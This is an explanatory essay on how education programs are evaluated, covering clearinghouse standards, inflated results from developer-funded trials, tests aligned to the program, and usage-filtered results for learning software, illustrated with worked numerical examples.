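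Straight Talk on Evidence also criticized favorable ratings for programs backed only by small, early studies, arguing that larger trials often overturn such results. This broader objection still applies, because a small study at a single site can earn a "promising" rating under the current handbook. That rating is accurate if readers take "promising" to mean "worth a larger trial". But ESSA lets schools spend school improvement money on programs at that tier, so the label also helps a company sell a program that may not work.

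In a companion piece, Straight Talk on Evidence criticized ratings that rest on minor outcomes. New Chance, a program for low-income young mothers, increased the share who earned a GED, a high school equivalency certificate, by 12 percentage points. But it reduced the share who earned a regular diploma by 3.5 points, and it did not improve participants' reading or employment or reduce their reliance on welfare. The clearinghouse rated the program's effects on completing school as potentially positive. The 2025 protocol still counts a GED as completing high school, so a similar study could get a similar rating today.

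### Stockard's case that the rules are too strict

Stockard (2014), in *What is a Valid Scientific Study*, argued that the clearinghouse discards most of the useful evidence. The dispute was over Reading Mastery, a reading program from a family of scripted curricula called Direct Instruction. In November 2013 the clearinghouse reported that it had found no study of Reading Mastery for beginning readers that met its standards. Stockard pointed out that other reviewers had found a great deal of research on Direct Instruction, and one had counted 304 studies with more than 42,000 students.

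Jean Stockard was then director of research and evaluation at the National Institute for Direct Instruction, which promotes these programs and helps schools use them, so the institute had an interest in a better rating for Reading Mastery. Readers can check her statistical arguments without trusting her motives, and some of them are good.

One is that sound studies can fail the 0.25 rule by bad luck. If chance alone forms two groups of n₁ and n₂ students, the standard error of the gap between them, in standard deviations, is roughly:

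√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For groups of 39 and 41, like those in the fictional trial, that is 0.22. The chance of a gap above 0.25 is then about 26% on one pretest and about 60% on at least one of three unrelated pretests. With 175 students in each group, the chance for a single pretest falls to about 2%. Researchers who use several tests, which is normally good practice, therefore run a higher risk of rejection. Stockard also traced the clearinghouse's citation for the 0.25 limit to a footnote in a paper about something else.

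This argument is strongest for randomized trials, where the groups differ at the start only by chance. Stockard reported that the clearinghouse had used the rule to reject randomized studies. Under the 2022 handbook, the rule does not apply to randomized trials with low attrition, and many with high attrition now only need to adjust for the pretest. The clearinghouse's protocol also lets reviewers judge findings separately when the pretests in a domain are not closely related, if officials agree.

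The rule is easier to defend for quasi-experiments. When schools choose a program, a large gap between the groups at the start may indicate other differences that nobody measured. Stockard replied that Direct Instruction's average effect, 0.89 in one summary, is far bigger than the gaps that lead to rejection. But that average comes from the kind of studies whose reliability is disputed.

Stockard's other main objection was to the rule against having a single school or district in either group. She accepted that one teacher per group is a confound, but thought it excessive to discard a comparison of two schools that each had many classrooms. The clearinghouse has kept the rule. More classrooms would reduce the influence of any one teacher, but they would not show whether one school had a better principal or had just changed its timetable. The 2022 handbook also still rejects comparisons of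 one year's third graders with the previous year's, a design Stockard recommended for schools. The clearinghouse acknowledges there that some other excluded designs could give credible evidence, and says it has not yet written standards for them.

To test whether the rules made any practical difference, Stockard analyzed 37 of the Reading Mastery studies that the clearinghouse had excluded. The average effect was large, and it was about the same whether or not a study met any particular criterion. This is some evidence that the rules made little difference, but it is limited because every study had failed at least one criterion, leaving no group of fully acceptable studies for comparison. If most of the studies shared a bias, such as enthusiastic schools volunteering for the program, their results would be similar but still wrong.

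The two complaints are compatible, because the clearinghouse used strict rules to admit studies and then gave too little attention to the differences among them. It excluded a quasi-experiment in two large schools, but gave a randomized trial in 12 classrooms as much weight as one in 38 schools. The 2022 changes fixed much of the problem with weighting but only some of the problem with admission.

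### The cuts of 2025

In February 2025 the federal government cancelled the clearinghouse's contracts, along with many others at the Institute of Education Sciences. Reviews later resumed, and the November 2025 protocol gave instructions for new ones. The switch to two reviewers and the use of AI tools should make each review cheaper, although the protocol attributes these changes to efficiency and quality and does not mention the cuts.

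In February 2026 Amber Northern, an adviser to the Secretary of Education, recommended in a report on the institute's future that the clearinghouse produce only practice guides and tools for educators. There is a reasonable case for this, because teachers can act on practice guides, whereas many reports on individual programs show only that the evidence is thin. But the guides do not focus on branded products, so a district choosing between two reading programs would have to rely on Evidence for ESSA, paid certifications or the sellers.

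The clearinghouse takes no money from the companies whose products it rates, which is a large advantage over a reviewer that charges them fees. But it depends on the government, which had influence over its work even before the cuts. The handbook's priorities for practice guides include topics favored by federal law or the department's leadership. The cancellations showed that the government could also halt the reviews for reasons unrelated to their quality. The federal definition of strong evidence for competitive grants relies on the clearinghouse's standards, so if the clearinghouse stopped reviewing individual studies, someone else would have to apply those standards.

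## The Johns Hopkins comparison of developer-paid and independent studies

A company can follow the clearinghouse's rules and earn its top design rating for a trial of its own product. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, led by Rebecca Wolf, examined whether such trials still make a product look better than it is. Their paper, *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020), compared developer-commissioned studies with independent ones, both from the clearinghouse's data. The developer-commissioned studies reported substantially larger effects, a difference the researchers called a "developer effect".

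The team presented this finding in a working paper in March 2019 and published it in a journal article a year later, with different figures. In the working paper, developer-commissioned studies reported benefits 70% larger than independent ones on average, and 80% larger across the 18 programs that had studies of both kinds. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, the team's own summary of the published article, gives a ratio of 1.7 between studies of the same program. The comparable figure in the working paper is the 80% (a ratio of 1.8), not the 70%.

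### Which studies counted as the developer's

According to *The dark side of education research* (Barshay, 2019), a news report on the working paper, Wolf's team analyzed roughly 170 studies of reading and mathematics programs, the oldest from 1984. The team classed 73 as developer studies and 96 as independent.

A study went into the developer group if the program's inventor, its distributor or an employee of either took part in the research, or if the developer paid outsiders to do it. The group therefore includes studies by professors who test reading methods they invented, even if they have nothing to sell, and studies by university teams that the developer hired, however careful those teams are.

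The ratio is therefore an average over different arrangements, and a buyer can't use it to find out whether hiring outsiders helps. Suppose in-house and commissioned studies were equally common, and the commissioned ones exaggerated benefits by a factor of 1.3. The in-house ones would then have to exaggerate by a factor of 2.1 to bring the average to 1.7. The two factors could also be much closer, because a company that hires an outside team may still decide whether anyone sees the report.

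Some studies did not disclose their funders, so Wolf often had to ask the researchers. If she missed any developer funding, an inflated study would have been counted as independent, making the measured gap too small.

Developer and independent studies also differ in ways that have nothing to do with who paid. One-to-one tutoring usually produces larger gains than a curriculum for a whole class, younger children usually gain more than older ones, and small studies usually report larger effects than big ones. If developers mostly ran small studies of tutoring in first grade, their results would look better for those reasons alone. The team used meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, and controlled for features like these. In simplified form, such a model is:

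effect size = baseline + b × (1 if a developer study, 0 if not) + adjustments for other features

The number b is the gap between developer and independent studies that are alike in every feature the researchers recorded. According to Barshay, the developer studies still showed larger benefits within many subcategories.

### Comparing studies of the same program

Controls can't account for everything that makes one program better than another. Perhaps companies pay for studies only when they already have a good product. A gap between developer-paid and independent studies would then reflect a real difference in the quality of the products.

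A made-up example shows how easily this could happen. A tutoring program has a true effect of 0.30 and a classroom curriculum has a true effect of 0.10, and every study measures these effects perfectly. The tutoring program has three developer studies and one independent study. The curriculum has one developer study and three independent ones. The averages are:

- developer studies: (3 × 0.30 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.25
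- independent studies: (0.30 + 3 × 0.10) / 4 = 0.15

The ratio is 1.7, although nobody has exaggerated anything. But the gap disappears when we compare the developer's studies of the tutoring program with the independent study of the same program.

This is why the 18 programs matter more than the other studies. When Wolf's team compared studies of the same programs, the gap in the working paper was slightly larger, at 80%. It should have shrunk towards zero if developers were simply studying better products. The published article likewise concludes that the programs developers evaluated "were not simply more effective" than the others.

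With only eighteen programs, the ratios of 1.7 and 1.8 are imprecise. Two trials of the same program may also test different things. The company may have revised the software between them, or the developer's trial may have recruited more enthusiastic schools.

### Why the developers' results are better

Wolf told Barshay that there were probably some cases of fraud, but "I wouldn't say it's fraud across the board". Developers believe in their products and want a study that presents them well. This can affect the results in several ways without anyone inventing data.

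The best-supported explanation is that developers publish their successes and withhold their failures. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers do this more often than independent researchers. They point out that independent researchers usually have grants from governments or foundations, which expect a report whatever the result, while a company can decline to release a disappointing study it paid for. Wolf speculates that companies "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away".

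Other research fits this explanation. Jacob notes in *A Framework for Learning From Null Results* that many large trials, especially the kind sponsored by the Institute of Education Sciences, have reported null results. These results are public and lower the average effect in independent studies. The Best Evidence Encyclopedia page *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* summarizes Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin's analysis of 645 studies, which found effects roughly twice as large in published articles as in unpublished documents. The analysis included only unpublished documents that reviewers could find, so it would miss any trial that a company never wrote up.

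Withholding results could produce the whole gap by itself. Suppose a program's true effect is 0.12, and its developer runs trials that each have a standard error of 0.10. The better half of such results will average about 0.8 standard errors above the true effect. If the developer publishes only that half, the published trials will average:

0.12 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20

That is 1.7 times the true effect, even though every published trial was run and reported honestly. The average would be the same if many companies with similar products ran one trial each and the half with the weaker results did not publish. If the trials were larger, with a standard error of 0.05, withholding the weaker half would give an average of 0.16, only 1.3 times the true effect. Developers seem unlikely to withhold as many as half of their trials, so other causes probably contribute.

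A developer could also publish a trial but leave out the tests on which students did badly. Wolf and colleagues raise this possibility but offer no separate evidence for it. Such evidence would be hard to get, because a reader usually can't tell from a report whether the researchers gave tests they didn't mention.

There is some direct evidence that developers drop students after assignment, but not much. When Wolf compared developer and independent studies, she found a developer study that had removed some students from the program group after they had been randomly assigned to it. At the 2019 conference, Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, recalled a study that left out struggling students who had not finished the program but kept weak readers, and their low scores, in the comparison group. These two cases establish that this happens, but not how much of the gap it explains.

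Developers may also give schools closer support during a trial than customers ordinarily get, which education researchers call "superrealization". This might be the hardest cause to judge, because the benefit to the students is real. If the company's best coach visits every trial school each week, but paying schools get a recorded webinar, the trial correctly measures something that no school can buy. For some programs, though, intensive support is part of the product. Success for All, a reading program for high-poverty elementary schools, comes with a full-time facilitator at each school and monthly visits from outside coaches.

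We can only guess how much of the developer effect comes from closer support. The nearest evidence concerns small studies, where the program's creators are often close at hand, as they are in developer studies. The Best Evidence Encyclopedia page describes a 2018 analysis of the clearinghouse's data that found smaller effects in larger studies. The researchers concluded that publication bias, stronger programs, weaker methods and superrealization might each explain part of the pattern, but that all four together did not explain all of it.

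Other choices can enlarge an effect size without changing what any child learns. Developers sometimes write their own tests, which the next section covers. They can also choose a narrower group of students. A gain of 3 points is an effect of 0.25 among students whose scores have a standard deviation of 12, but 0.38 among struggling readers with a standard deviation of 8. A company may have a good reason to test its program only on struggling readers, but for the same gain, its effect size will be larger than one from an independent trial in ordinary classes. For this reason, Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, want researchers to report gains in the test's own units alongside the effect size.

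### How well the finding holds up

The clearinghouse had screened all the studies in this collection for quality, so design review did not remove the gap. This would be expected if withheld results are the main cause, since reviewers can examine only the trials they are given. The gap could be quite different among studies outside the collection. A later paper that Wolf co-wrote acknowledges that the clearinghouse picks studies for various purposes and may not have a representative sample. Studies that would fail the review might show a larger developer effect, because nothing limits what their developers can do, but the 1.7 figure doesn't apply to them.

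Slavin, one of the working paper's five authors, had an interest of his own as a co-founder of Success for All. Education Next's *Robert Slavin* lists him as director of the Johns Hopkins research center and chairman of the Success for All Foundation, the nonprofit that has developed and distributed the program since 1996. Any study of Success for All that Slavin worked on was a developer study by the working paper's definition.

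It isn't clear which way this interest would bias the findings. A finding that developers exaggerate counts against Slavin's own early studies, but it helps programs with plenty of independent evidence, and Slavin and his co-authors claim that Success for All is one of them. *Success for All*, by Cheung, Xie and colleagues including Slavin, reviews 33 years of research on the program. They reported an average effect of 0.24 across 17 studies and wrote that researchers unconnected to the program had done most of the evaluations. If buyers cut the effects in rivals' studies by 40% and left those of Success for All alone, the program would look considerably better by comparison. The review would count as developer research under the Johns Hopkins definition, since one of its authors chaired the organization that distributes the program.

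The finding doesn't depend on this team alone. Barshay reports that another group found a developer effect in 2016, in a smaller set of mathematics studies from the clearinghouse. Wilson, Marryat and Thompson (2020) found the same pattern outside education, in trials of psychosocial programs for children. Using a strict definition based on known financial conflicts of interest, they found much lower effects in independent studies than in studies with developer involvement. Wolf also asked researchers who had heard her 2019 talk whether the result surprised them, and all of them said no.

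A more serious doubt is about the order of the trials. Outsiders seldom fund a large trial unless the program already looks promising, often because of the developer's own results. Some of those early results were high partly by luck, so the later, independent trials would report smaller effects on average even if every developer had been scrupulous and published everything.

This is an example of the winner's curse, which Simpson (2022) explains in *A Recipe for Disappointment* by comparing trials to auctions. The winner of a sealed auction tends to be someone who bid too much. Similarly, the trials with the highest results tend to be ones where chance raised the result. Simpson also expects effects to fall as a program moves from a pilot to a large trial in ordinary schools, because the students are more varied and the tests are less closely tied to the program.

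Controlling for sample size would remove some of this but not the selection by past success. Looking at programs whose independent trial came first could separate the two explanations. If the developer's later trials still reported larger effects, the order of the trials could not be the reason. Until someone does this, it seems fair to treat 1.7 as an estimate of the difference between developer and independent results, and to assume that developers' own conduct accounts for somewhat less than that.

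### What to make of a reported effect of 0.20

Suppose a company's trial reports an effect of 0.20. Dividing by the ratio gives a rough idea of what an independent trial of the same program would report:

0.20 / 1.7 = 0.12

An effect of 0.20 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 58th, and an effect of 0.12 would move them to the 55th. A principal choosing between two similar programs, one with a result of 0.15 from an independent study and the other with 0.20 from a developer-paid study, should probably lean towards the first.

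Dividing a developer-funded result by 1.7 is a reasonable first guess, but it doesn't correct the result of any particular study. It would be unfair to developers who publish every study and exclude no participants, while others may have exaggerated by far more than that. The rule also works badly for negative results. It would change a published effect of −0.10 to −0.06, even though a developer's willingness to publish its own failure is a reason to believe the original figure.

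The right discount also depends on how precise the study is, as Simpson's account of the winner's curse makes clear. Picture a large set of trials in which the true effects are centered on zero and vary with a standard deviation of T. If one trial in the set has a standard error of SE, the best estimate of its true effect is:

reported effect × T² / (T² + SE²)

In Simpson's illustration, T is 0.5 and SE is 0.25, so a reported effect of 0.60 shrinks to 0.48. An effect from a less precise trial would shrink more, because chance influences it more.

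Simpson then applied a more flexible version of this method to 106 randomized trials from the Education Endowment Foundation, a UK charity that funds tests of teaching programs. The foundation publishes every report, so withheld failures could not have distorted the set. Even so, a result that was only just significant was about 2.5 times as large as the best estimate of the true effect, and there was a 16% chance that the true effect went in the opposite direction.

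The adjustment reversed the order of some programs. The reported effect was 0.43 in a trial of Butterfly Phonics and 0.36 in a trial of a graduate coaching program. Because the phonics trial was less precise, the adjustment lowered its effect more, to 0.19, compared with 0.30 for the coaching program. A school that chose Butterfly Phonics for its higher reported effect would probably have chosen the less effective program.

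If the company's trial had a standard error of 0.10, its result of 0.20 would be just significant, and the same model would shrink it to about 0.08. With a standard error of 0.05, the model would shrink it only to about 0.16. Dividing by 1.7 gives 0.12 in both cases, which is too high for the first and too low for the second.

These UK figures don't transfer directly to an American company's trial, because the discount depends on the set of trials a study belongs to. The foundation's trials used demanding tests in ordinary schools, where true effects are often small. Simpson's method also needs a set of trials with no missing failures. Buyers rarely have one for developer-commissioned studies, which makes the exact discount hardest to calculate for the studies that most need it. Dividing by 1.7 and then applying the full winner's-curse adjustment would also overcorrect, because both partly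 correct for the same lucky results.

The problem is much milder in some fields. Simpson cites estimates by Erik van Zwet and Andrew Gelman that just-significant results overstate the true effect by a factor of about 1.7 in a set of psychology studies (the match with the developer effect is a coincidence). The factor is only 1.15 in a set of phase III medical trials, which are large, late-stage tests of a treatment. The medical trials were probably much better able to detect the effects they were designed to find. These estimates don't compare studies by who paid for them. Barshay notes that critics have long accused drug companies of the same biases that Wolf found in education, and education researchers have borrowed their main remedies from medicine.

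### Disclosure and preregistration

Wolf wants studies to disclose conflicts of interest prominently and at the start, and wants educators to pay more attention to whether research is independent. Wilson and colleagues propose that journals publishing trials of psychosocial programs adopt a standard declaration of interests, based on the one recommended by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Disclosure takes little effort, and it would have saved Wolf a lot of correspondence. It helps readers know when to discount a result but not by how much, and it doesn't recover the results of unpublished trials.

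Disclosing who funded a study also helps only if readers take it into account. The Johns Hopkins center that measured the developer effect also runs Evidence for ESSA, whose ratings don't account for who funded a study. Busy principals therefore have to discount developer-funded results themselves, and they may never have heard that those studies report effects 1.7 times as large as independent ones.

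Preregistration addresses more of the likely causes. Researchers file their design, tests and planned analysis in advance, so anyone can compare the plan with the report and see whether they left out a test or dropped some students. Readers can also find registered trials that never produced a report. The Society for Research on Educational Effectiveness launched a registry for education studies in 2018, and Wolf and colleagues recommend preregistration to reduce selective reporting.

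But preregistration helps only if developers register every trial before it begins, and a company that plans to relabel its failed trials as pilots has little reason to register them. Barshay points out that researchers in schools often have to adjust a trial when something isn't working with the teachers or the timetable. A good registry has to allow and record such changes, and someone has to judge whether the reasons for them were good.

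Journals have moved slowly in this direction. Since April 2022, the *Journal of Research on Educational Effectiveness*, which published the Johns Hopkins article, has required authors to disclose their open research practices, but it does not require the practices themselves. Wolf's later paper on test types, submitted before the rule took effect, had public data and code but no registered analysis plan.

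There is little direct evidence that either remedy shrinks the developer effect. A good test would compare the gap between developer and independent studies before and after a registration rule. The Education Endowment Foundation is the closest thing to a working example. Its evaluators normally publish a protocol and a statistical plan in advance, and the foundation puts every final report on its website. Only 20 of the 106 trials that Simpson examined had significant results, so any school can read 86 results that a company might have been tempted to withhold. The foundation can insist on this because it pays for the trials and does not sell the programs.

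## Tests written by the people who made the product

A company that sells a vocabulary program can test students on the words it taught them or on vocabulary in general. Suppose the program teaches 200 words over a year. At the end, its students know 60% of those words, while similar students without the program know 40%. The company's own 40-question test covers only taught words, so the program group averages 24 points and the other group 16. If the standard deviation is 8 points, the effect size is:

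(24 − 16) / 8 = 1.00

A general test might draw its 40 words from 5,000 that students of that age could meet. On average only 1.6 of the 40 will be words the program taught, so the expected gain is 1.6 × 0.20 = 0.32 points. With the same standard deviation, the effect size is:

0.32 / 8 = 0.04

An effect of 1.00 would move an average student to the 84th percentile, and an effect of 0.04 would move them to the 52nd. Yet both effects come from the same students, who each learned about 40 extra words.

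The company's test is over-aligned, meaning it covers material that only the program group studied. A higher score therefore shows little more than that those students had the lessons. A test's format can cause the same problem if only the program group has practiced that kind of question.

Developers and researchers write most over-aligned tests, but a standardized test can be over-aligned too. If a program teaches algebra to sixth graders and the comparison group hasn't started algebra, any algebra test will favor the program. A developer's test can still be fair if both groups study the same content and only the teaching method differs.

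### Material that only one group studied

Slavin and Madden, in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, examined studies that the What Works Clearinghouse had accepted by February 2008. They picked out those with at least one over-aligned test and compared the average effects on the two kinds of test:

| | Reading (10 studies) | Mathematics (7 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Over-aligned tests | +0.51 | +0.45 |
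| Other tests | +0.06 | −0.03 |

Better programs can't explain the difference, because it was about as large within the ten studies that used both kinds of test.

These averages come from few results, though. The +0.06 for reading is the average of six, which range from −0.46 to +0.47. The lowest is from a study of Daisy Quest, software that teaches young children to hear the separate sounds in words. On tests of those skills, children who used Daisy Quest scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than children who had used unrelated software, but 0.46 lower than children who had learned the same skills from a teacher. The tests were over-aligned in the first comparison and fair in the second. Without the comparison with a teacher, the +0.06 would rise to about +0.17, which still leaves a large gap.

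Over-aligned tests affected the clearinghouse's ratings at the time. Daisy Quest received the highest possible rating, mostly because of such tests. Saxon Math, a middle school program, received the same rating because one randomized study found an effect of +0.65 on a test keyed to the program. Other studies of Saxon Math had found effects near zero on conventional tests.

Slavin and Madden sorted the tests themselves, using the rules of the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, a series of reviews that already excluded over-aligned tests. The clearinghouse's leaders objected that alignment is a matter of degree, so reviewers can't draw the line reliably. Alignment does vary by degree, since even a general vocabulary test will include a few taught words, but disagreements over borderline tests seem unlikely to explain a gap of nearly half a standard deviation.

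### Larger collections of studies

Later researchers sorted tests by who wrote them, which is easier to establish than what each group studied. Rossiter and colleagues note that Cheung and Slavin's 2016 analysis of 645 studies found roughly double the effects on tests designed by researchers as on independent tests. In a HuffPost column, Slavin described Marta Pellegrini's analysis of the reading and mathematics studies the clearinghouse had accepted. The average effect was +0.52 on tests made by researchers or developers and +0.19 on independent ones.

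Wolf and Erica Harbatkin (2023) examined the question in more detail, again with the clearinghouse's data. Their analysis covered 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes in reading, behavior, and science and mathematics subjects. According to a summary by EdCentral, they sorted the tests into four classes:

- **Independent and broad:** a test by outsiders that covers a whole subject.
- **Independent and narrow:** a test by outsiders that covers one part of a subject.
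- **Developer:** a test by the developer of the program.
- **Researcher:** a test by the authors of the study.

The average effect was larger on tests made by developers or researchers than on independent tests, even with controls for study quality and program features. Within the same study, the gap was between 0.24 and 0.32 standard deviations, which is larger than many programs' entire effect on an independent test.

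Wolf and Harbatkin also concluded that independent tests and tests made by developers or researchers measure mostly different things. A program that raises scores on its developer's test may therefore do little for scores on an independent one. They question whether schools should choose programs by their results on developers' and researchers' tests, when schools have to improve results on independent ones.

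Wolf and Harbatkin's data can't fully separate a test's authorship from its breadth. Studies often did not include a copy of the developer's or researcher's test, so they couldn't classify those tests as broad or narrow. Some of the gap may arise because these tests are narrower, not because of who wrote them.

This gap is separate from the developer effect, which depends on who runs or pays for the study. A company that pays for a study and writes its test could benefit from both, but the two advantages probably overlap, so discounting the results in full for each would correct too much.

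### Effects on individual questions

An average score can't show whether a program improved students' vocabulary in general or only helped them with a few particular questions. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) therefore analyzes students' answers to each question. It covers 54 effect sizes from 32 randomized trials in the United States, India, Liberia and other countries. Researchers wrote 35 of the tests for their own trials, and the other 19 were independent.

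The average effect was 0.10 on the independent tests and 0.24 on the researchers' tests. Gilbert and Soland then estimated each program's effect on every question and measured how much those effects varied within each test. If a program improves the skill a test is meant to measure, scores should rise about equally on every question. Gains concentrated in a few questions are less likely to carry over to a different test of the same skill.

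Effects varied more across questions on the researchers' tests, with a standard deviation of 0.20, than on the independent tests, with 0.10. Tests with more uneven effects also tended to have larger overall effects. In one trial of a first-grade literacy program, the average effect on a 24-question vocabulary test was about 0.5, but the effect on one word was more than 3. If the overall effect were a simple average, leaving out that word would reduce it to about 0.4. The program had reportedly not taught the word, "settle", directly, so teaching to the test is not an obvious explanation.

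Adjusting for unevenness reduced the gap from 0.14 to 0.12, so unevenness explained about 15% of it. That share is uncertain, because the adjusted gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.19. The number of questions, their range of difficulty and the consistency of the scores did not explain the gap.

These figures differ considerably from those that Gilbert and Soland (2024) gave in an earlier version of the paper:

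| | November 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 45 | 54 |
| Randomized trials | 30 | 32 |
| Average effect on independent tests | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gap between researchers' and independent tests | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Gap after adjustment | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Share of the gap explained | about 40% | about 15% |

The gap narrowed between the two versions mostly because the average effect on independent tests rose. The average effect on researchers' tests barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.24. Gilbert and Soland dropped seven outcomes from the first version, mostly measures of attitudes and social development, and added 16. Six of the seven independent tests they added came from a single trial of a kindergarten literacy curriculum. Effects were larger on researchers' tests in both versions, but the size of the gap depends on which trials are included.

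Individual questions account for much more of the gap under another method. Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome Measure Used*, estimated each program's effect twice, first combining all the questions and then limiting the influence of questions with unusual effects. Across 34 datasets from 22 trials, the gap was substantially smaller in the second estimate. In a summary of this research, Halpin gives average effects of 0.30 on researchers' tests and 0.05 on independent ones, and attributes 68% of the difference to effects on particular questions.

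The difference between 15% and 68% may come partly from the methods. Halpin and Gilbert corrected each trial's result, while Gilbert and Soland checked whether trials with more uneven tests reported larger effects. The two papers also used different sets of trials.

Neither method would detect a test that is over-aligned throughout. In the vocabulary example, the program taught all 40 words on the company's test. If students gained equally on each word, adjusting for unevenness would leave the effect size of 1.00 unchanged. Over-alignment could therefore explain more of the gap than either figure suggests. Differences between programs could also explain some of the gap, because few of Gilbert and Soland's trials used both kinds of test. Wolf and Harbatkin's comparisons within studies are better evidence on that point.

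### When a narrow test is fair

A broad test can miss what a program teaches. Slavin and Madden imagine a biology course in which students repeat classic experiments, such as Pasteur's work on spontaneous generation. A general science test might detect no benefit, even if the students learned a great deal about those experiments. Six weeks of good lessons on fractions may hardly change scores on a test covering a full year of mathematics.

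Broad tests also have practical drawbacks. Sims, Anders and colleagues argue in *Experimental education research* that randomized trials designed to compare programs, for example by using broad standardized tests, have often been of limited practical use, with small effects and imprecise estimates. A test can also be too hard to show early progress. A child who has learned the sounds of letters but can't yet read a sentence will score zero on a test of reading speed.

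Slavin and Madden accept that over-aligned tests can be useful in individual studies, especially while a program is still in development, but they object to averaging the results with those of other tests. In one of their examples, students who take Latin do 2.0 standard deviations better on a Latin test than students who don't, and no better on an English vocabulary test. The average of 1.0 would be useless to a school, which would need the Latin result if it wanted students to know Latin and the vocabulary result if it wanted them to have a larger English vocabulary.

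Even then, the Latin result shows only that students learn some Latin when somebody teaches it to them. To find out whether the course teaches Latin well, researchers would have to compare it with another Latin course. The narrow test would then be fair to both groups and probably more informative than a broad one. The study of Daisy Quest made this kind of comparison, between the software and a teacher, and the software did worse.

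There is also some evidence that narrow content does not explain the whole gap. Gilbert and Soland cite a 2021 meta-analysis of educational apps for children up to third grade. In that analysis, tests written by researchers produced larger effects even after the analysts accounted for whether a test covered a limited skill, such as naming letters, or an open-ended one, such as vocabulary.

### What an effect size describes

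Ignoring developers' tests would not make the remaining effect sizes comparable. Simpson, in *The misdirection of public policy*, argues that an effect size reflects the whole design of a study, including the comparison group, the range of students and the test. He illustrates this with two farmers who test different fertilizers on beans. Both fertilizers produce beans that average 11 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The first farmer compares them with untreated beans, which average 10 cm, and the second with beans grown in manure, which average 10.5 cm:

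- first farmer: (11 − 10) / 1 = 1.0
- second farmer: (11 − 10.5) / 1 = 0.5

The first fertilizer's effect size is twice as large, but its beans are no longer.

Simpson does not blame the researchers who run such studies. In one of his examples, 14 of 28 children practiced finding gaps and unclear passages in texts, and then all 28 tried to find them in a similar text. The trained children found 1.28 more on average, an effect size of 0.83 or 0.89 depending on which standard deviation the analyst uses. A closely matched test was a sensible way to find out whether the training had worked. The problem arises when analysts compare that 0.83 with the effect of a different program on a different test. Simpson suspects that rankings of teaching methods partly reflect how easy it is to design a sensitive study of each method.

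Rossiter and colleagues, writing for the Center for Global Development, found large distortions even when studies measured reading speed in the same unit, correct words per minute. Across studies in low- and middle-income countries, one extra word per minute was equivalent to anything from 0.03 to 0.55 standard deviations, with a median of 0.06.

Two early reading programs show how this happens. Children in a Kenyan program read 14 more words per minute than the comparison group, whose scores had a standard deviation of 29. Children in a Ugandan program read about 2 more words per minute, but 96% of the comparison group scored zero, so the standard deviation was only 4:

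- Kenya: 14 / 29 = 0.48
- Uganda: 2 / 4 = 0.50

The published estimate for Kenya was slightly lower, at 0.40. A reader who saw only the effect sizes would think the programs worked about equally well, but the Kenyan children gained seven times as many words.

This is harder to correct when researchers write their own tests. On those tests, one extra correct answer was worth between 0.08 and 0.80 standard deviations, and correct answers on different tests may not be equivalent. A reader can convert an effect on reading speed back into words per minute, but custom tests have no such common unit. The range is probably narrower in American schools, where fewer children score zero.

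Simpson's argument is a good reason to distrust rankings of products by effect size, but a much weaker reason to doubt the evidence on who writes the test. When one study uses both developer-written and independent tests, the program and the comparison group are usually the same for both. That removes most of the differences he describes, yet the gap in effect sizes remains.

### The rule at Evidence for ESSA

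According to the HuffPost column, Evidence for ESSA at first excluded all tests made by researchers or developers. It now accepts one if there is proof that the test is valid, evidence that it does not favor the program, and a reason why no standard test would work. The What Works Clearinghouse doesn't base a program's rating on such tests in most areas of reading and mathematics.

The vocabulary company could probably meet the first condition, since its test may accurately measure whether students know those 40 words. It would fail the second, because the comparison group never studied them. It would also struggle to meet the third, because standard vocabulary tests already exist. A company that teaches a subject with no standard test would have a better case if it compared its program with another way of teaching the same material.

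The condition that a test not favor the program is likely to be the hardest to check. Reviewers need to see the test questions and know what the comparison group studied, but many study reports include neither.

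## Trials of learning software and AI tutors run by their makers

A developer can choose which students to count even when the test is independent. Many studies of learning software report results only for students who used the program as recommended, and these can be a tiny share of those who had access to it.

### Results for the students who followed the instructions

In Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), Laurence Holt looked at studies of four popular mathematics programs. Each study reported a respectable gain for students who used the program as recommended:

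| Program | Study | Gain among recommended users |
|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 2022, by Khan Academy researchers | 0.26 |
| i-Ready | 2019 | 0.22 |
| DreamBox | 2016, by Harvard researchers | 0.20 |
| IXL | 2023, by IXL | 0.14 |

Khan Academy recommended at least 30 minutes a week, and 4.7% of students in its 99-district study used it that much. Holt describes the shares for the other programs as similarly low, and Horn (2024), in *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math*, puts all four at roughly 5%.

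Suppose Khan Academy caused the whole gain of 0.26 and the other students gained nothing. The average gain across all students would then be:

0.047 × 0.26 = 0.012

That is a gain of about half a percentile point for an average student. The other students may have learned something from their shorter sessions, which would raise the average. But the 0.26 may be too high, because students who practice for 30 minutes every week aren't typical.

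A made-up example shows how large this bias can be. A district gives 1,000 students a program that has no effect and keeps 1,000 similar students as controls. Only 100 students use the program as recommended. They are diligent, and would have scored 0.4 standard deviations above average anyway, so the other 900 average about 0.044 below. The results depend on whom the researchers count:

- recommended users against all controls: 0.40 − 0 = 0.40
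- everyone assigned against all controls: (100 × 0.40 − 900 × 0.044) / 1,000 − 0 = 0

The first comparison makes a useless program appear to have a larger effect than any in the table. Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing the 100 users with controls who started with similar scores. But those controls may be less diligent or have less committed teachers, and nobody knows which of them would have used the program if they'd had it.

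There is some evidence that heavy users differ from other students. Holt cites a study of Zearn, another mathematics program, in Washington, DC. The students who used it most were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income areas. The Khan Academy study found no such pattern, although students from similar backgrounds can still differ in motivation.

### Counting everyone who was assigned the program

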